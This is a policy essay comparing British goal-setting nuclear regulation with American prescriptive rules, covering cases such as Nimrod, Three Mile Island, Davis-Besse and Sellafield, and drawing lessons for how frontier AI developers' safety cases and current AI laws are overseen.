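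Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told a nuclear industry conference that the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that proved fatal. The engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft had no part in writing the case, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases, which were often long, obscure and written by consultants who might never have seen the equipment, and auditors checked the process rather than the substance.

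Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and told the conference they were "invaluable" when properly used. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and giving front-line staff a major role in writing them.

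No independent regulator like ONR oversaw the Nimrod. The ministry owned the aircraft, bought the safety case and decided whether to accept it, and Britain created a separate military aviation regulator only after the review. The crash is therefore weak evidence against a regime in which an independent regulator can refuse permission, but stronger evidence against the present arrangement in AI, where Anthropic and Google DeepMind judge their own safety cases. QinetiQ's failure also suggests that hiring an outside reviewer does not help much if the reviewer has no reason to raise objections.

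### The American debate over the British model

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. Many Americans looked to the North Sea for a better way to regulate. William Reilly, co-chair of the presidential commission on the spill, said in Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US* that the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times the North Sea's. The commission and the American Petroleum Institute both endorsed safety cases, although the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) that some companies were already worried about delays to new wells.

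Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, opposed the idea. She objected to the secrecy and to the level of risk that British guidance tolerated, a yearly chance of death of up to 1 in 1,000 for an individual. That figure is a ceiling, and the ALARP duty still applies below it. She also wrote that companies need to spend no more than about $1.5 million to save a life. But the guidance she cites valued a life at £1 million and generally set the test at six times that amount, which better fits the idea of gross disproportion.

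Steinzor's evidence on performance is harder to dismiss. HSE inspected 100 North Sea installations and reported in 2007 that the physical plant was in poor condition at more than half. The ventilation systems meant to keep gas and smoke away from the crew failed to some degree in 64% of tests. Managers relied on paper risk assessments to compensate for worn-out equipment. In 2009 drilling contractors reported 48 lost-time injuries in European waters and 32 in American waters, over about 33 million hours of work in each. The reporting was voluntary and unaudited, and Steinzor concedes that minor injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. British waters had seen no major catastrophe since Piper Alpha. She wanted the United States to require the best available failsafe equipment, open the compliance documents to outsiders and impose heavy civil and criminal liability.

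Offshore, the United States required operators to run audited safety and environmental management systems, the subject of Ships and Oil's *SEMS and the Safety Case*. Unlike Britain, it did not require them to have a safety case accepted by a regulator. American rulemaking procedure may have been an obstacle, as well as industry opposition. Hopkins, in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, examined the requirement to justify major federal rules by their costs and benefits, which is hard to do when the rules are meant to prevent rare disasters.

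The argument started again after a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012. The fire endangered 19 workers, and more than 15,000 residents sought medical attention. In December 2013 the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published a draft report urging California to adopt safety cases. *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* (2013) announced the draft. The next month the board declined to accept the report. Only the chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, voted in favour, according to KQED's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Delays Decision on Safety Regulations* (2014).

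In November 2014 the board unanimously approved a final version. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* (2014) described it as repeating the call for safety cases, but the board's announcement, *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014), called for California to strengthen its existing process-safety rules. California did so in 2017. Its refineries must now do more detailed hazard analyses, but they do not need a regulator to accept an overall argument that they are safe.

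### Safety cases in name only?

Some safety engineers think AI researchers have similarly borrowed only part of the safety case method. In the usual AI safety case, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, the developer builds a system, tests it before release and argues that the tests found nothing dangerous. Safety engineers start the argument before they build anything, and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. They consider an aircraft safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and treat the absence of crashes in testing as only part of the evidence.

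Feakins and colleagues want developers to start by listing the hazards. Developers should remove each hazard if they can, and otherwise make it less likely or less harmful. They should then record the remaining risk and who accepted it. If the hazard is a model helping with biological weapons, developers would examine what dangerous material the training data contained, how later training limited its use, and which safeguards would catch the requests that still got through. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published sketch on cyberattacks for placing evidence directly under a safety claim, without an argument to connect the two.

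This matters for the nuclear comparison because Buhl and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues support safety cases partly by pointing to their use in other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI developers leave out most of what those industries do, the industries' experience is weak evidence of whether safety cases will work for AI.

One reply is that tests of the finished system have to matter more for AI than for aircraft, because engineers choose the shape of a wing, while a model's abilities emerge from training without being designed one by one. Clymer and colleagues also said that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training, and Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed the rest of a system's life. But developers do choose a model's training data and methods, and a safety case that ignores those choices leaves out some of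 the best opportunities to reduce the risk.

Other AI researchers doubt the whole approach. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues agree that this is a fair complaint about paper exercises, but say a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. They are less sympathetic to risk cases, which they say the Ministry of Defence considered as a replacement for safety cases and rejected.

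They also object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards. A standard is static, they say, whereas a safety case should change with the system and its setting. This also counts against Schuett and colleagues' plan to move from principles to rules. A developer that can satisfy a standard by copying last year's argument may not notice that one of the argument's assumptions no longer holds for its new model.

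But the two positions overlap. Feakins and colleagues themselves want industry standards for particular hazards, and cite the car industry's safety standard as a model. Lord Cullen recommended a mixture of goals and fixed rules for oil platforms. A regulator could make a proven precaution compulsory and still require the developer to argue that the whole system is safe. Standards become dangerous when a developer can win approval just by meeting them.

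### Where current AI laws stand

Most AI laws now in force or about to take effect require a developer to publish a safety framework but don't require a regulator to approve it. The three federal proposals would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Who sets the safety standard | Who judges compliance | Can anyone refuse or stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
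| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer, in its own framework | The state attorney general | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, in its own framework | State authorities | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The developer, in its own framework | State authorities, with independent auditors from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act sets broad duties, and the developer sets its own risk limits | The European Commission | Not beforehand, but the Commission can restrict a model afterwards |
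| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations | Yes, the government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | A new Commerce Department regulator, through its evaluations | Independent verification organisations | Yes, release would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

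California's SB 53 is a little like goal-setting regulation, because each large developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. But a British nuclear licence requires "adequate" arrangements, and ONR decides what is adequate, whereas SB 53 doesn't require anyone to find a developer's framework adequate. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little. The law is prescriptive mainly about paperwork, such as publishing the framework and reporting incidents on time.

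New York's law is similar but requires faster reporting. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 also set a goal by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers, which the other two states do not, and was the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors can expose a company that breaks its promises but have no power to withhold a licence.

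Europe comes closer to the British regime. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and leaves most of the method to them. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice agree to define what risk they will accept and to send the Commission a report explaining why each new model stays within it. The report resembles a safety case, but a developer can release the model without waiting for the Commission to accept it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026).

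*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three American proposals and describes the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The Act would resemble American nuclear regulation if developers won approval by passing fixed tests, and British nuclear regulation if they won it by persuading the regulator.

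The SAFE AI Act is closest to the American nuclear model. The government would set the standards, and its evaluators would work inside the companies, much as the NRC's resident inspectors do at reactors. They would test models before internal use as well as before public release, closing a gap in any law that applies only at release. One provision is closer to the British approach: the regulator could make developers "specify" and then "adhere to" limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. If developers wrote those limits themselves, they would be bound much as a British reactor operator is by the limits in its own safety case. Most measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

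## How well each nuclear regime has performed

Supporters of goal-setting and prescriptive regulation disagree about which is safer, which costs less, which works better for new technology and which needs a stronger regulator. Half a century of nuclear regulation offers some evidence on each question. But the two countries differ in their reactors, companies and politics, so most of that evidence is weaker than either side would like.

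### Safety

The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant happened at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed from misleading instrument readings that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and most studies have found no detectable effect on the health of people nearby.

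Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in much the same way at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they recovered. Nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the industry and the NRC had equated compliance with a mass of regulations with safety. This is probably the strongest evidence against prescriptive regulation in the American record.

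Davis-Besse had a second near miss in 2002. Boric acid leaking through a cracked nozzle had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC's staff had suspected cracks and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the owner had influenced the delay. The plant's licence already prohibited any such leak and the NRC failed to enforce that clear rule, so prescription was not obviously at fault.

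Britain has had no reactor accident like Three Mile Island since 1974, but in April 2005 workers found a serious leak at THORP, a used-fuel reprocessing plant at Sellafield. A pipe had broken from metal fatigue and spilled about 83 cubic metres of nitric acid containing dissolved fuel, including about 160 kg of plutonium. The leak had probably started the previous summer, and staff had missed or explained away the signs for months. A sealed concrete cell contained the liquid, and nobody was hurt. The operator pleaded guilty to breaching three licence conditions and was fined £500,000. Staff at THORP failed to take the warnings seriously despite the plant's safety case, as staff at Davis-Besse had despite the American rules.

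These events cannot show which regime is safer. Since 1975, American power reactors have run for very roughly 4,700 reactor-years with one meltdown, and British reactors for about 1,300 with none. If British reactors melted down at the American rate, the chance of seeing no British meltdown in that time would still be about 76%. Even at ten times that rate, it would be about 6%.

The reactors differ too. Most of Britain's are gas-cooled, with a large mass of graphite that heats up slowly and gives operators more time to respond, but they lack the kind of containment building that held at Three Mile Island. THORP was a fuel reprocessing plant, not a reactor. The countries also learn from each other's accidents, so some of the safety of British plants comes from American experience.

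Reports of smaller incidents are more plentiful, but they depend on what companies notice and what regulators publish, so a long list might reflect either a dangerous site or a diligent inspector. *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) describes falling lead blocks, a damaged container of special nuclear material and the failure of both the main and back-up air supplies to workers in sealed suits, all between April and September 2026. In October, ONR's chief inspector called the industry "safe and secure" while reporting safety shortfalls at Sellafield and closer supervision of the Hartlepool reactors, according to *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (nuclear-news, 2026).

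Workplace deaths provide far more data. Accidents killed 651 employees in Britain in 1974, the year of the Health and Safety at Work Act, and 124 workers in the year to March 2025. Deaths were already falling before the Act, which is often credited with the decline, and millions of jobs have since moved from mines and factories to offices and shops. In the United States, where workplace safety law relies more on detailed standards, deaths also fell, from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023, while the workforce grew. The American death rate is still several times Britain's, although the American figures include road crashes and the British ones do not. The British record suggests that replacing detailed rules with general duties need not make work more dangerous.

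### Cost and delay

Britain's regime looks worse on cost. The Fingleton review found that the nuclear industry had an "excellent safety record" but that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It attributed much of this expense to regulation, and its best example is the objective for public radiation exposure during normal operation.

ONR starts from a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, which British guidance treats as broadly acceptable. It assumes that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's risk of fatal cancer, however small the dose, so the corresponding dose is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Regulators lowered their dose targets in 2006 because the industry's doses had fallen, although estimates of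 the risk had hardly changed.

Formally the objective is only a guide for inspectors, but companies often treat it as a requirement, and Fingleton gives examples from the British assessment of Hitachi-GE's boiling water reactor:

- The designers added expensive air filters that reduced the radiation dose by about one ten-thousandth of the legal limit.
- Some inspectors wanted to apply a 30 cm limit on lifting fuel, taken from the very different Sizewell B reactor. One way to comply would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

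Companies contribute to the problem. One told the taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said nobody had asked. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on a new building by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection, which the law already allowed.

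Fingleton also found that companies, often through consultants, write safety cases to satisfy the regulator, and that the documents have become too long for the people running the plant to use. The review recommended shorter cases that operators write for themselves. It also recommended that ministers, rather than ONR, define tolerable risk, because how much risk to accept in return for nuclear power is a judgement about what society values. Regulators would then presume that a risk below the broadly acceptable level was already as low as reasonably practicable.

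Another proposal would replace the "gross disproportion" test with a proportionality test. According to Fingleton, the current test in practice lets a plant at the basic safety level refuse an improvement only if it costs ten times its benefit, and the ratio falls to one at the basic safety objective. These proposals aim to repair goal-setting regulation, and Fingleton did not recommend adopting American-style rules.

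The review does not show how much of Britain's high cost comes from goal-setting. It also blames slow ministers, planning law, overlapping regulators and companies with little competition. Some of the costs are unrelated to nuclear safety. Carbonez (2026), in *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development*, reports that three measures to protect fish at Hinkley Point C will cost more than $926 million. One of them, a network of underwater speakers, should save fewer than one salmon a year. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex reject the wider case for reform, arguing that it rests on assumption rather than evidence and plays down the safety risks.

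The government accepted all 47 recommendations and promised to carry them out by the end of 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers said they would:

- ask an expert panel to define broadly acceptable and tolerable risk for the nuclear industry by June 2026
- define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which is more cautious than dropping the term
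- create a commission to settle disputes between regulators
- keep the legal dose limits and the assumption that any dose carries some risk

Progress has been slower than planned. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, judged that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant headway by the end of September (summarised in Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). The risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR had moved faster on the parts it controlled. It published shorter guidance on safety cases in June, and later a policy telling inspectors that "relevant good practice", the established methods they use as a benchmark, is not a legal requirement. The final version of its revised safety principles was due in December (nuclear-news, 2026, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*).

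Culture may be harder to change than guidance. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026) describes a joint reply that industry leaders and regulators sent the Chancellor in November to a letter about excessive risk aversion. Nobody yet knows whether any of this has made reactors cheaper.

American reactors have not been cheap either. The latest ones, at Vogtle in Georgia, went about as badly wrong as Hinkley Point C:

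| | Hinkley Point C, England | Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Two EPRs, 3.2 gigawatts in total | Two AP1000s, 2.2 gigawatts in total |
| Cost expected at approval | £18 billion (2015 prices) | About $14 billion |
| Later cost | £31–35 billion (2015 prices), EDF's estimate in January 2024 | About $35 billion, including financing |
| First reactor expected at approval | 2025 | 2016 |
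| First reactor, later date | 2029–2031, EDF's estimate in January 2024 | July 2023 |

EDF says British regulations forced 7,000 changes to the EPR design, which added 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. But the EPR that EDF built at Flamanville, under French regulation, was 12 years late and cost about four times its original budget. At Vogtle, construction began before the detailed design was finished, and the reactor's supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The owners of two more Westinghouse AP1000 reactors in South Carolina spent about $9 billion before abandoning them. Both Britain and the United States had gone decades without starting and finishing a new reactor and had lost many of the skilled people needed to build one. This lack of recent experience probably explains more of the overruns than the difference between goal-setting and prescriptive regulation.

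Both regulators assessed the AP1000, which allows a closer comparison. Westinghouse applied to the NRC in March 2002 and received certification in January 2006, just under four years later. It requested changes in 2007, and the NRC certified the amended design at the end of 2011. The British assessment took nearly ten years, from 2007 to March 2017, but Westinghouse paused it for more than two of them because it had no British customer. The NRC also had a head start because it had already certified a smaller version of the design, the AP600. The American reviews took about eight years including the amendment, and the British one took about seven excluding the pause.

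### Adapting to new technology

Goal-setting regulation should adapt more easily, because its goals are not tied to a particular technology. Much of the American Part 50 was written for water-cooled reactors. A company with a different kind of reactor had to ask the NRC which rules applied and seek exemptions from the rest. This was slow, but in December 2023 the NRC approved construction of Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt.

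The NRC has tried to remove the problem with Part 53, an optional licensing route in force since 29 April 2026. It sets safety criteria and lets the applicant propose features to meet them. Stephenson Harwood's *Redesigning nuclear regulation* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two countries' reforms, notes that Part 53 also allows reactors nearer to large populations if the benefit justifies the risk, permits smaller or remote operating crews, and drops the separate study of an aircraft hitting the reactor. Some of these changes make the method more flexible, but others require less of the applicant. If Part 53 reactors turn out cheaper, it will be hard to tell which kind of change was responsible.

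Congress had ordered a rule of this kind in January 2019, so it took more than seven years. President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025 to speed things up. It required the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months and to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application. It also required the agency to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, an assumption Britain has chosen to keep.

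In mid-2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called it possibly the most consequential in a generation. By December at least three of the wider changes were final: Part 53, the narrower role for the NRC's advisory committee, and a rule on reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has already authorised and tested. Under that last rule, an applicant can use the earlier authorisation as evidence that the design works, but must explain how any changes to the design or its site meet the NRC's requirements. Part 57, a separate set of licensing rules for very small reactors, was still a proposal when the NRC issued that rule.

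Britain changed its process without writing a new set of rules. Developers can ask ONR and the environmental regulators to assess a design before choosing a site, and until this year they were expected to complete three steps in order. Since 22 May 2026 they have been able to stop the assessment partway and go straight to licensing, or pursue both at once. The regulators still require the same level of detail before they grant a site licence or allow nuclear construction. They aim to finish an assessment within two years of judging the design ready, so a developer may wait longer.

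ONR will also make more use of foreign regulators' work. According to Stephenson Harwood, ONR considers whether it has enough information about the foreign review, whether the other regulator's standards are equivalent, and how much the issue matters to safety. For the fuel and control rods of Holtec's SMR-300, a small American reactor, ONR only needed to check the foreign assessment. It had to investigate a new steel and concrete structure in GE Vernova's BWRX-300 further. Most of Britain's detailed expectations are guidance, so it could make these changes faster, but developers can be less certain that the regulator will keep to those expectations.

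The two regimes have also started to deal with AI inside nuclear plants. In 2022 and 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency ran two trials in a "sandbox", where regulators, companies and AI specialists discussed possible uses before anyone had to submit a safety case. One trial covered AI that helps engineers judge whether plant structures are sound, and the other covered AI that controls a robot in a confined radioactive space. The participants favoured starting with uses where a mistake would do little harm, and backing up the AI with conventional protection, because they had no good way to quantify its reliability.

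The NRC asked the Southwest Research Institute, an engineering research organisation, to look for gaps in how its regulatory guides cover AI. In 2024 the institute reported eight kinds of gap. For example, some guides assume that a person will carry out a task or be present in the control room, and guidance for ordinary software does not deal with systems that learn from data. A British company would not have to wait for new guides, but it would still have to explain why anyone should trust the AI. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published a joint paper on AI, with much the same advice for all three countries. Neither regime has much experience yet with AI whose failure could cause an accident.

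### Demands on the regulator

Staffing ratios don't show whether goal-setting needs more regulators. ONR has more than 600 staff and the NRC has about 2,800, or about 67 people per operating power reactor in Britain and 30 in the United States. But ONR has only about 17 people for each of Britain's 36 nuclear sites, most of which have no working reactor, while the NRC has about 50 for each of its 54 power plant sites. Neither ratio is a fair comparison, because ONR's staff also regulate Sellafield, defence sites and ordinary workplace safety on nuclear sites, and the NRC's also deal with fuel factories, research reactors and radioactive materials in hospitals and industry.

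ONR recovers about 95% of its costs from the companies it regulates, and the NRC recovers most of its annual budget of a little under $1 billion the same way. This protects both regulators from some government spending cuts but makes it harder for them to prepare for technology that nobody has yet applied to use. Fingleton notes that ONR can charge for research and staff training only if it links them to something it already regulates.

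Expertise probably matters more than staff numbers. The review found that inexperienced inspectors and company staff tend to be too cautious and treat guidance as a checklist because they lack the confidence to depart from it. A goal-setting regime that runs short of experts can therefore become prescriptive without anyone deciding that it should. The UK government admits that regulators' pay has not kept up with the skills they need. The Environment Agency told ministers that finding enough nuclear experts would be "critical" to the reforms, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

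The United States has the same problem under prescriptive regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) lists the NRC's capacity to review applications among the issues that broader permitting reform would leave unresolved. In September 2026, a House committee unanimously approved six bills that deal with NRC staffing, hearings, independent technical review and other matters. The NRC also has to rewrite its rules while it reviews new designs, which is work that a regime with fewer rules mostly avoids.

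Neither approach works well if the regulator cannot say no. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf for the AI Now Institute, warned that governments racing to power AI data centres were weakening nuclear safety standards and the independence of regulators. Guerra and Khlaaf were especially worried about the United States. Executive Order 14300 called for staff cuts and faster decisions at the NRC, and in June 2025 the president dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a public reason.

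Britain's pressure is milder and comes mostly through legislation. The government plans to give ONR a legal objective to further the government's goals for growth, climate and national security. Ministers say safety standards will stay in line with international norms, and Fingleton wanted ONR's safety decisions to remain free from outside intervention. But 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) raises the question of how much the reforms might reduce regulatory independence. The risk may be greater under goal-setting, because an inspector who gives way to pressure can describe the decision as a judgement about what is proportionate. Under a fixed rule, the government usually has to change the rule or grant an exemption, which is easier for outsiders to see. But a regulator can also fail to enforce a fixed rule, as happened at Davis-Besse.
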